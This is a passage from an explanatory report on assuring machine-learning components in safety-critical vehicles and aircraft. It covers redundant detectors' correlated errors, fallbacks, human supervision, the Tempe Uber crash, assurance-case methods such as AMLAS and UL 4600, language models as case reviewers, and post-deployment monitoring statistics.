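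The F-16 system has an easier task than a pedestrian monitor because hills are mapped and don't move. AVSI, an aviation research group, has asked when a monitor-and-switch design cannot work. It surely cannot work when checking an answer is as hard as producing it. For example, a monitor that has to find pedestrians to check a pedestrian detector is itself a pedestrian detector and has similar weaknesses.

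In June 2026, the FAA issued *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a three-year project that assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which means deciding what an aircraft should do once something has gone wrong. The report calls for AI-specific standards and certification processes, and for more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together. Because run-time assurance depends on real-time monitoring, the call for more monitoring research supports developing the approach further, but it also gives regulators a reason to be careful about how much credit they give it now.

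### Do separately trained networks fail together?

Two networks trained on similar images could make similar mistakes, so one may not make up for the other's errors as engineers often hope. Software written separately by different programmers had this problem because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains, people trained alike make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, tested this with pairs of small image classifiers. They measured how closely the errors coincided with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For two networks that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

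p² + ρp(1 − p).

Pairs of networks trained on the same images had a correlation of about 0.7. Giving each network different images, a different architecture and different starting weights reduced the correlation only to about 0.6. Nearly all of the reduction came from the different images.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera detector with one that uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, on 187,544 objects in real traffic. The table shows the overlap, calculated from the published results of both studies.

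| Pair | Error rates | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained networks, handwritten letters | 10% each | 1.1% | 6.5% | 0.58 |
| Two separately trained networks, small colour photographs | 34% each | 11% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Camera and lidar, objects within 10 metres | 19% and 16% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| Camera and lidar, objects at 10 to 30 metres | 43% and 31% | 13% | 20% | 0.29 |

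Using different sensors reduces the overlap far more than separate training does, but does not remove it. The lidar results make both detectors look worse than they would on a real car, because each frame is scored separately, an object counts as missed if the detector puts it in the wrong place, and some of the objects are barely visible to either sensor.

If the same correlations held for detectors that each miss 10 pedestrians in 1,000, two separately trained camera networks would miss about 6 of the same pedestrians in 1,000, and a camera and lidar pair about 1.7. Detectors with independent errors would miss 0.1 of the same pedestrians in 1,000. Nobody has shown that the correlations stay the same as detectors improve, and they could well rise, because better training removes the easy errors and leaves cases that no sensor on the car can detect, such as a child hidden behind a van.

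The choice of algorithm can matter more than Gottschalk and colleagues found, since their two architectures differed by only one layer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more varied methods on small photographs. The errors of two similar convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Li and colleagues, two of whom work for the insurer Munich Re, also warn that products built on the same pretrained model can inherit its defects. Two suppliers may therefore sell a car maker supposedly independent detectors that share most of their weights. A standard should require suppliers to disclose the pretrained models and public data sets they used.

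Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested up to five detectors in a driving simulator. One detector made errors on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. All five made the same error on 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but five independent detectors would all have been wrong on only about 1% of objects, even if each had been wrong on 40%. When they paired two versions from the same detector family, both were wrong on 14.5% of objects, about twice the share for the best pairs from different families.

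No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. When the detectors disagree, choosing a rule means trading missed pedestrians against false alarms. If the car brakes whenever any detector reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes more often for pedestrians who aren't there. If it waits for all the detectors to agree, a single weak one can prevent it from braking.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different errors. This reduced the average correlation to zero, but each network became less accurate. They calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which is 30,000 encounters in the earlier example.

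Sensors can fail together for reasons unrelated to training. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. A standard could require developers to list these conditions, such as fog, low sun, a power cut or a knocked sensor mount, and to show which channel still works in each one and which directions that channel covers.

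### When stopping is not safe

Every safeguard described so far ends in a fallback, usually stopping. Two projects on keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a runway or taxiway show how much these safeguards depend on stopping being safe.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing aircraft that a neural network helps to steer using camera images. Separate monitors check the aircraft's position using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. If they detect a problem, a contingency manager can slow or halt the aircraft. Halting on a taxiway is usually just a nuisance, so the monitors can be set cautiously.

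Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft just after touchdown. They rate both wrong steering data and lost steering data as catastrophic at touchdown speed. An input filter protects the network by rejecting unfamiliar images, but if it rejects the images from every camera, the aircraft has no guidance, which is as catastrophic as the wrong guidance the filter is meant to prevent.

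As a simple illustration, Paul and colleagues describe a design with three cameras, each with its own network, that raises an alert if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. At one image per second, the rate at which the training images were taken, an aircraft rolling at 25 metres per second would cover 250 metres before the alert. A real system would run faster, but a faster alert would still not show which result to trust. The alert also would not sound if all three networks were wrong in the same way. This could happen at night, because darkness affects all three cameras at once and the network's squared error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. Paul and colleagues list reliable detection of failures during operation as an open question.

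An aircraft in flight, a ventilator in use and a car on a level crossing have no safe state to switch to, so the backup has to keep doing the job, at least until the machine can stop safely. In these cases, a standard should give no credit for a fallback that only switches the function off.

Many systems also have options short of stopping. The National Academies committee suggests that a car that cannot identify an object should slow down, turn up its headlights at night, and leave a very wide margin around anything unfamiliar that might move. These responses do little harm when the alarm is false, so designers can set the monitor to trigger them early.

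### Can a person act as the backup?

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function. Paul and colleagues instead assign their system the highest assurance level whether or not a pilot can override it. This is sensible for a landing roll, because the pilot may have only a second or two to notice a wrong turn.

Time is often short on roads too. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 78 metres, the edge of its required range, a supervising driver must start braking within 2.6 seconds to avoid a collision. A driver who takes three seconds hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

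Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in earlier studies took about three seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. In their own simulator study, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency. People react faster in an emergency, but all these drivers were responding to an alert. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no alert, and the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking.

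People are bad at noticing rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Watching a pointer is duller than watching a road, but the double jumps were far more frequent than the failures of a good automated car.

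Human supervisors can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Although the drivers had been told the system's limits, 21 of the 76 crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. They had seen it but expected the car to deal with it. Checking their gaze would not have revealed this over-trust.

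### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

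Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. She had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and seldom reviewed video from inside its cars.

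Volvo had also built the car with a conventional backup, automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, but they are strong enough to suggest that Uber turned off a better safeguard than the one it relied on.

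### When supervision earns credit

The argument for human supervision is that people and neural networks fail for different reasons. Someone who has never seen a horse-drawn carriage on a main road still knows not to drive into one. In the test-track study, the automation did not respond to the obstacle, so the car would have hit it every time if the driver had not stepped in. Of the 76 drivers, 55 avoided it.

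A supervisor who pays attention two-thirds of the time and catches 90% of the software's failures while attentive will catch 60% overall. This reduces a failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 250, which is well worth having but far less than the hundredfold reduction from an independent monitor that catches 99% of failures.

The supervisor's errors also depend on the software's record. If developers make the software ten times more reliable, and the supervisor relaxes and pays attention only a third of the time, the combined failure rate falls from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 1,400, less than a sixfold improvement. The total risk still falls, but a developer cannot measure how well supervisors perform with an early version and assume they will perform as well with a later one.

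Human supervision works best when people have time and can see the error. A pilot can consider advice on cruising altitude for minutes and compare it with the flight plan. A remote operator can study the scene around a stopped vehicle before letting it continue. For emergencies that last a few seconds, it makes more sense for the person to have control and the machine to monitor, as in the F-16 and in ordinary automatic emergency braking, because boredom does not affect a machine's monitoring.

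When developers rely on a supervisor, a standard should require them to measure the supervisor's catch rate under realistic conditions, including late in a shift. Airport security services already do something like this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which both tests the screeners and keeps them alert. Car developers could stage failures on a test track without warning. To support a catch rate of 90%, supervisors would need to catch about 30 staged failures in a row, and the test would need to include enough supervisors to show that the result does not depend on a few unusually careful people.

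## How should the evidence be combined and judged in an assurance case?

By this stage, a developer may have test results, data records, a proof about one part of the system and a measured catch rate for its supervisors. None of these alone shows that the system is safe enough to deploy. In an assurance case, the developer explains why the evidence as a whole does, and someone else decides whether the explanation is good enough.

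### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 2,000". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a test report, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The context gives the conditions under which the claim should hold. Engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for steps in the argument and circles for evidence. The trees can become very large. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

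A very short case for a pedestrian detector, using the earlier limit of 1 failure in 2,000 dangerous encounters, might look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector is safe enough to trigger emergency braking | Claims 1 to 4 |
| Context | Rural roads in daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, working radar and brakes | Description of the operating domain |
| Claim 1 | A limit of 1 failure in 2,000 dangerous encounters is strict enough | Hazard analysis; data on how often such encounters happen |
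| Claim 2 | The detector met the limit in testing | 6,000 test encounters without a failure |
| Claim 3 | The test encounters resemble those the car will have on the road | Comparison of the test set with recorded traffic |
| Claim 4 | The network in the car behaves like the one the team tested | Repeated tests on the car's own computer |

The argument is that the top claim follows if all four lower claims are true. Claim 3 is the weakest because engineers can compare the test set with real traffic only on properties that somebody thought to record. They can measure what claims 2 and 4 describe, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind claim 1.

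A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only remove a reason to believe the claim. If the detector misses a cyclist's passenger in a later trial, that is evidence against claim 2. If the people who labelled the test images overlooked some pedestrians, claim 2 may still be true, but the 6,000 clean encounters no longer support it. The developer can answer that doubt by rechecking the labels. If a doubt can't be answered, the case should record it so that whoever approves the system knows about it.

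### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known method for writing such a case for a learned component. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

| Stage | What the developers must produce | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
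| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, derived from the system's hazards and independent of the technology | Identify people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, with evidence that they capture the stage 1 requirements | Draw boxes at most 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the whole person |
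| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | Show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Record why the team preferred one candidate's balance of misses and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and a justification of that data | Test people who are partly hidden, in fog and low light |
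| 6. Deployment | Results from the model in the complete system, and a log of the errors or broken assumptions to expect | Repeat the tests after compressing the weights for the car's computer |

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and developers fill in the blanks. They can also return to earlier stages. For example, if the model fails in fog at stage 5, the team may need new images, a new model or a different requirement.

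AMLAS covers only the component. Its first template assumes that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements, so a perfect AMLAS case could support a detector with a dangerously lax limit. AMLAS also gives more detail on what developers must produce than on how good it must be. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that producing the evidence takes a great deal of work, mostly by hand.

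### What the SMIRK case contains

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS in full for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system. Besides the pedestrian detector, SMIRK has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The team tested both on about 209,000 verification images.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
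| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image bursts with more than one miss, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, mostly of simple shapes such as pyramids and of children whose position it got slightly wrong. The safety cage solved this by rejecting all the shapes, but it also rejected many real pedestrians. Misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972, which the team accepted because the miss rate was still below 7%.

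The last row is a failure that the safety case records as a pass. The written requirement allows at most 1% of bursts to contain more than one miss, but the results use a limit of 3%. The team had formally inspected the requirements with reviewers from several organisations. Reviewers could easily overlook the mismatch if they inspected only one of the two documents, because each makes sense on its own.

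More worryingly, the detailed results show that with the safety cage on, SMIRK missed 3.8% of the men in the verification images and 0.13% of the women. The team's log of known errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, about 22% of whom SMIRK missed, but not the higher miss rate for men. The internal test images show no such gap, so the cause may be one or two simulated figures that the safety cage classified as unusual. In a real car, this thirtyfold difference would need an explanation before release, even though the overall miss rate meets the requirement.

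In complete simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the pedestrian within 20 metres. It never braked for a simple shape. Outsiders can find the weaknesses in this assurance case only because Borg and colleagues published all of it, which commercial developers almost never do.

### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600, which Philip Koopman largely drafted, requires a safety case for the whole of a self-driving product, including its sensors, maintenance, software updates and the people around it. It lists the topics a case must address, with long sub-lists of hazards, common mistakes and unusual situations, but it sets no pass mark for a pedestrian detector. Some items are mandatory, and developers can leave out others if they explain why. They must also choose measurements that would reveal after release if a claim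 was wrong, and have an independent assessor examine the case. The lists make it harder to forget something that other engineers already know about, but the assessor must still judge how well the developer has dealt with each item.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, focuses on the reasoning itself. Chen and colleagues describe the five kinds of step it permits. A developer can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, calculate it from other claims, or support it directly with evidence. Each step can have a "side claim" that justifies it. For example, splitting the pedestrian case into four claims needs a side claim that the four leave nothing out.

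*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for arguments that are deductive wherever possible, meaning that the top claim must be true if the claims below it are. This moves doubt into claims that an assessor can see and question, but does not remove it. Developers must also search systematically for defeaters and record their answers to them, stopping only when they believe no credible new information would change the decision. For an open road, this is more of an aim than a test anyone can pass. Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of dividing up claims so that nothing is left out. They propose one based on the stages of development and six sources of error, such as people, materials and measurement.

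### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaked fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Haddon-Cave review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as London Review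 of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* recounts, but the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Because of that assumption, the work became a paperwork exercise. The review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that the ministry's team then rated the fire hazard around the hot pipe as tolerable. So the fire hazard was listed, but nobody examined it properly. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted its contractor's work with little challenge.

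A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles without a death could face the same temptation. The review recommended shorter documents, to be called risk cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the six qualities the review recommended for them: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" is the most demanding of these for learned components, because the people who build and run the system must write the case themselves instead of hiring a consultant.

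### Do assurance cases improve safety?

The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. One accident cannot show whether safety cases help on average, and there is little research that could. Paterson and colleagues cite projects that applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and emergency braking. These projects show that engineers can follow the method. The York team is still studying whether it produces clear safety cases, which is a more modest goal than reducing accidents.

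Comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would be hard, because serious accidents are rare and industries often adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are also changing their equipment, management and regulator. Researchers could more easily plant known flaws in a set of designs and compare how many of them engineers find with and without writing a case. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the main reason to require assurance cases for learned components is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody yet has a set of rules that would make a pedestrian detector safe if developers followed them.

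### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

An assessor rarely believes a claim completely, so researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the claims below it. Some use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities together, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. Rushby (2017) points out that DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A and only 26 at Level D, so some assurance must be lost at the lower level, but nobody can say how much without a measure of confidence.

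Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims about the pedestrian detector. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. They may well not be independent, since a team that misjudged how people behave near traffic could have got both claim 1 and claim 3 wrong. Without assuming independence, the answer lies anywhere between

1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80% and 95%.

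It is 80% if no two claims are ever wrong together, and 95% if they are always wrong together.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The proposers usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and showed that the techniques could then give implausible answers.

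Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a gap in the evidence. If a system has ten hazards, and the assessor is 99% confident that the developers have controlled each of nine but has no evidence about the tenth, which counts as zero, the average confidence is still a respectable 89%. Multiplying the ten figures would correctly give zero.

Supporters of numerical confidence estimates have responded by using only limits that hold however the doubts are related, such as the 80% to 95% range above. The developers of one such method report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. This answers the mathematical objection, but the limits can become too wide to be useful. With 34 items of evidence, the number in SMIRK's case, 99% confidence in each guarantees only 66% confidence overall, and with 100 items the guaranteed minimum is zero.

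Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, argue that no single measurement can express confidence (cited in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). In Assurance 2.0, numbers can supplement an assessment of the logic and the defeaters but cannot replace it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried the method on an argument about cyberattacks and found that the numbers were hard to produce, but that trying to produce them helped improve the case. It also found that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds.

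No reply has answered the objection that the starting figures are opinions. An expert who says "95%" about claim 3 has no record of similar claims to check it against, and the figure cannot account for defeaters that nobody has thought of. A standard should therefore not set a minimum overall confidence. It could still have assessors give a range for each claim, because this shows where more work would help. If an assessor is only 80% sure that the test encounters resemble real ones, another 100,000 similar tests cannot raise the confidence this argument supports above 80%.

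### Who should judge the case?

Yu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer prepares and reviews the case and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. Many industries add an independent assessor between the two.

| Judge | Expertise | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Know the system best, but may share the designers' blind spots | Everything, including failed experiments | Strong, since a delay costs their employer money |
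| An independent assessor | Can specialise in both safety and machine learning, though few people do | Whatever the contract allows | The developer pays and can choose someone else next time |
| A regulator | Sees cases from many companies, but may lack machine learning specialists | Can have legal powers to demand evidence, but often arrives late | No profit from approval, but possible political pressure and reliance on the industry's experts |

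Outsiders have to reconstruct reasoning that the designers already know. Yu and colleagues warn that in a case of several hundred pages this can become "industrial archaeology", and that reviewers may fall back on checking the presentation. Insiders may worry about liability. Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest it, even for a car that exists only in a simulator.

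On paper, the Nimrod had all three kinds of judge, but the ministry that operated the aircraft was also in effect its own regulator. The Independent reported that the review named ten people as contributing to the failures, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. An independent adviser who asks no difficult questions does not make an assurance case more reliable.

DO-178C requires more independent checking as the danger increases. Rushby counts 33 of 71 objectives that require someone independent at Level A, compared with 8 of 62 at Level C and 5 of 26 at Level D. A standard for learned components could do the same, allowing self-assessment for minor functions and requiring an outside assessor wherever an error could kill. The regulator should choose that assessor, or at least receive the report directly, so that the developer cannot shop around for a favourable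 one. The assessor also needs the right to run new tests on the actual model, since the developer chose which results to include in the case.

One assessor may not be enough to judge an assurance case. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports how two reviewers graded 172 defeaters, or objections, for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The reviewers graded how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement reached at most 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the reasons behind the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same grade 56% of the time, slightly less often than chance would produce. If experts disagree this much about single objections, a standard should require two of them to write down their views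 of a whole case before they confer.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read 500 pages without tiring, so researchers have started to test them as reviewers. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and early 2025 review four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving system. They used several kinds of instructions and repeated the runs, which produced 960 reviews. A human assessor rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

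Detailed instructions helped a lot. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 when it received step-by-step instructions and an example. It was better at explaining its objections than at making useful ones, and its usefulness rating was a poor 3 when it had to criticise the substance of an argument. The models' agreement on how good the cases were was close to chance.

The four models' mistakes included referring to parts of a case that did not exist and failing to notice claims that had no support. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the same label, G3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had supporting evidence, although one did. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels, which a few lines of ordinary code could find every time.

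These results do not give an accuracy rate, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the four cases. They are also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. To fix both problems, evaluators could plant known flaws in real cases and count how many a current model finds and how many it reports that do not exist. The mismatch between 99% and 3% in SMIRK's documents would be a good test item.

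Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the grading of defeaters written by GPT-4. They trained a small classifier mainly on defeaters that the two human reviewers had graded alike, then tested it on those they had graded differently. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but this figure appears to count a grade as correct if it matches either reviewer. The classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also approved almost everything, giving the top grade in 169 of 184 decisions.

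An assessor can safely use a language model to suggest more defeaters, because a bad suggestion only takes time to reject. Using one to dismiss defeaters or approve a case is much riskier, because a system with a missed flaw may then be deployed. If the developer used the same model to write the case, the model's review is hardly independent.

### When a checklist is the better instrument

A prescriptive rule tells developers what to build or which evidence to supply, and an inspector checks that they did. The argument that this makes the product safe stays with the people who wrote the rule. Such rules work best when a danger is well known and has a proven remedy that an inspector can see. A rule that kept fuel pipes away from exposed hot surfaces, with regular inspections, would probably have protected the Nimrod aircraft better than any argument about its fire risk.

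Several requirements for learned components are already of this kind. An inspector can check whether frames from one video appear in both the training and test sets, whether two people labelled a sample separately, and whether the network in the car is identical to the version in the test report. These checks take little effort and are hard to dispute, and two inspectors will usually get the same answer. A page of them may be enough for a robot behind a fence with a switch on the gate, and requiring the team to write 34 documents might leave them less time to check the fence.

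Checklists fail where nobody knows exactly what to require. A developer could tick "test data include fog" after collecting only three photographs, and no item will cover a kind of vehicle that first appears next year. Claims 1 and 3 in the pedestrian case depend on the particular car and roads, so they need an argument rather than a checklist.

A standard can use both, as UL 4600 partly does, if it makes clear which takes priority. Failing a basic check, such as the separation of training and test data, should block approval however persuasive the rest of the case is. Otherwise a skilled writer could explain the failure away, or an assessor could let nine well-controlled hazards make up for one that is poorly controlled.

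## What must be monitored and controlled after deployment?

An assurance case written before release is largely a prediction about roads, patients or flights that nobody has seen yet. Once the system is in use, its operator can check the prediction, limit the harm if it was wrong, and control any changes to the learned component.

### Releasing in stages

A company can start with a few machines in easy conditions and add more as evidence accumulates. Rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a maker of driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

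A 50,000-mile stage exposes frequent problems but not rare ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per stage. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of finishing a stage without an injury crash.

Making the rollout stages much longer would expose the public to the risk they are meant to measure, so the decision to expand must be based partly on milder, more frequent events. The stages must also include the conditions that matter. Software released to a few cars in July, for example, will encounter few school buses.

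### Indicators tied to claims

Each measurement that UL 4600 requires after release tests a claim in the safety case. The short case for a pedestrian detector contained four claims, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What to measure in use | What would cast doubt on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1 failure in 2,000 dangerous encounters is strict enough | Dangerous encounters per hour | More than one in 10,000 hours |
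| The detector meets that limit | Pedestrians whom the radar or later images reveal but the detector missed | More misses than the tests predicted |
| The test encounters resemble real ones | Share of driving at dusk, in rain and near schools | Conditions that were rare in the test set become common |
| The network in the car behaves like the tested one | Its answers to a stored set of images | Any answer that changes |

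Developers should decide before release what they will do when a measurement crosses its limit. Otherwise the people who built the system will have to choose between stopping it and finding a reason to disregard the measurement.

Some of these measurements reveal changes much sooner than others. If 1,000 cars each drive 1,000 hours a quarter, the earlier assumptions imply about 100 dangerous encounters a quarter and 0.1 failures to respond to a pedestrian. The company would notice a doubling of encounters within three months, but could easily miss a doubling of failures for years.

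### How soon can a count reveal a problem?

If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, and the operator expects λ of them in a quarter, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The operator picks a count that triggers an alarm, then calculates the chance of reaching it at the normal rate and at twice that rate.

| Incidents expected per quarter | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
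|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 4 | 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 18% |

When one incident is expected per quarter, lowering the alarm threshold from 4 incidents to 3 raises the chance of catching a doubling to 32%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm to 8%. The operator could instead count over ten quarters, which brings the expected number back to 10 and the chance of detection to 84%, but people would have lived with twice the risk for two and a half years by the end of the count.

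A running total makes better use of small counts. Each quarter, the operator adds the number of incidents to the total, subtracts a fixed amount between the normal and the doubled rate, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The best amount to subtract for telling a rate of 1 per quarter from a rate of 2 is 1.44. Quarterly counts of 2, 3, 1 and 3 never reach 4, but they bring the total to 3.24. Developers can calculate how often a stable system would reach a given total and set the alarm accordingly.

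False alarms also accumulate across indicators. An operator who watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of quarters. A standard should therefore set the false alarm rate for the whole monitoring programme, or staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

### When a leading indicator misleads

Counting rare harms is a slow way to detect a problem, so operators need leading indicators, which are frequent events that tend to precede harm. If a fleet normally brakes hard 200 times a quarter, an alarm set at 224 has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 86% chance of catching a rise of only 20%. The California DMV now requires companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck.

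Hard braking may have little to do with injuries. If the detector starts missing some pedestrians, the car will brake for fewer of them, so the hard-braking count would fall as the car became more dangerous. California's older indicator had a similar weakness, because companies reported how often the automation disengaged during tests and could lower that figure by telling safety drivers to step in less. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the revised draft of the state's rules replaced those annual reports with reports of system failures, monthly for driverless testing and quarterly for deployed fleets.

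A standard should require developers to show that an indicator predicts harm, for instance by checking whether districts or software versions with more hard braking later have more injuries per mile. They would need to check again after a major update, because a new version may brake hard for different reasons. Events closer to the harm are safer choices of indicator. For example, if a car recognises a pedestrian half a second too late but still stops in time, the same delay could kill someone on a wet road.

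### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

Drift is distribution shift that develops during use. Operators can look for it in the inputs (such as patients' ages), the outputs (such as the share of patients who trigger an alert), or the accuracy. Only checking accuracy shows whether the component has become worse, and this requires someone to determine the correct answers.

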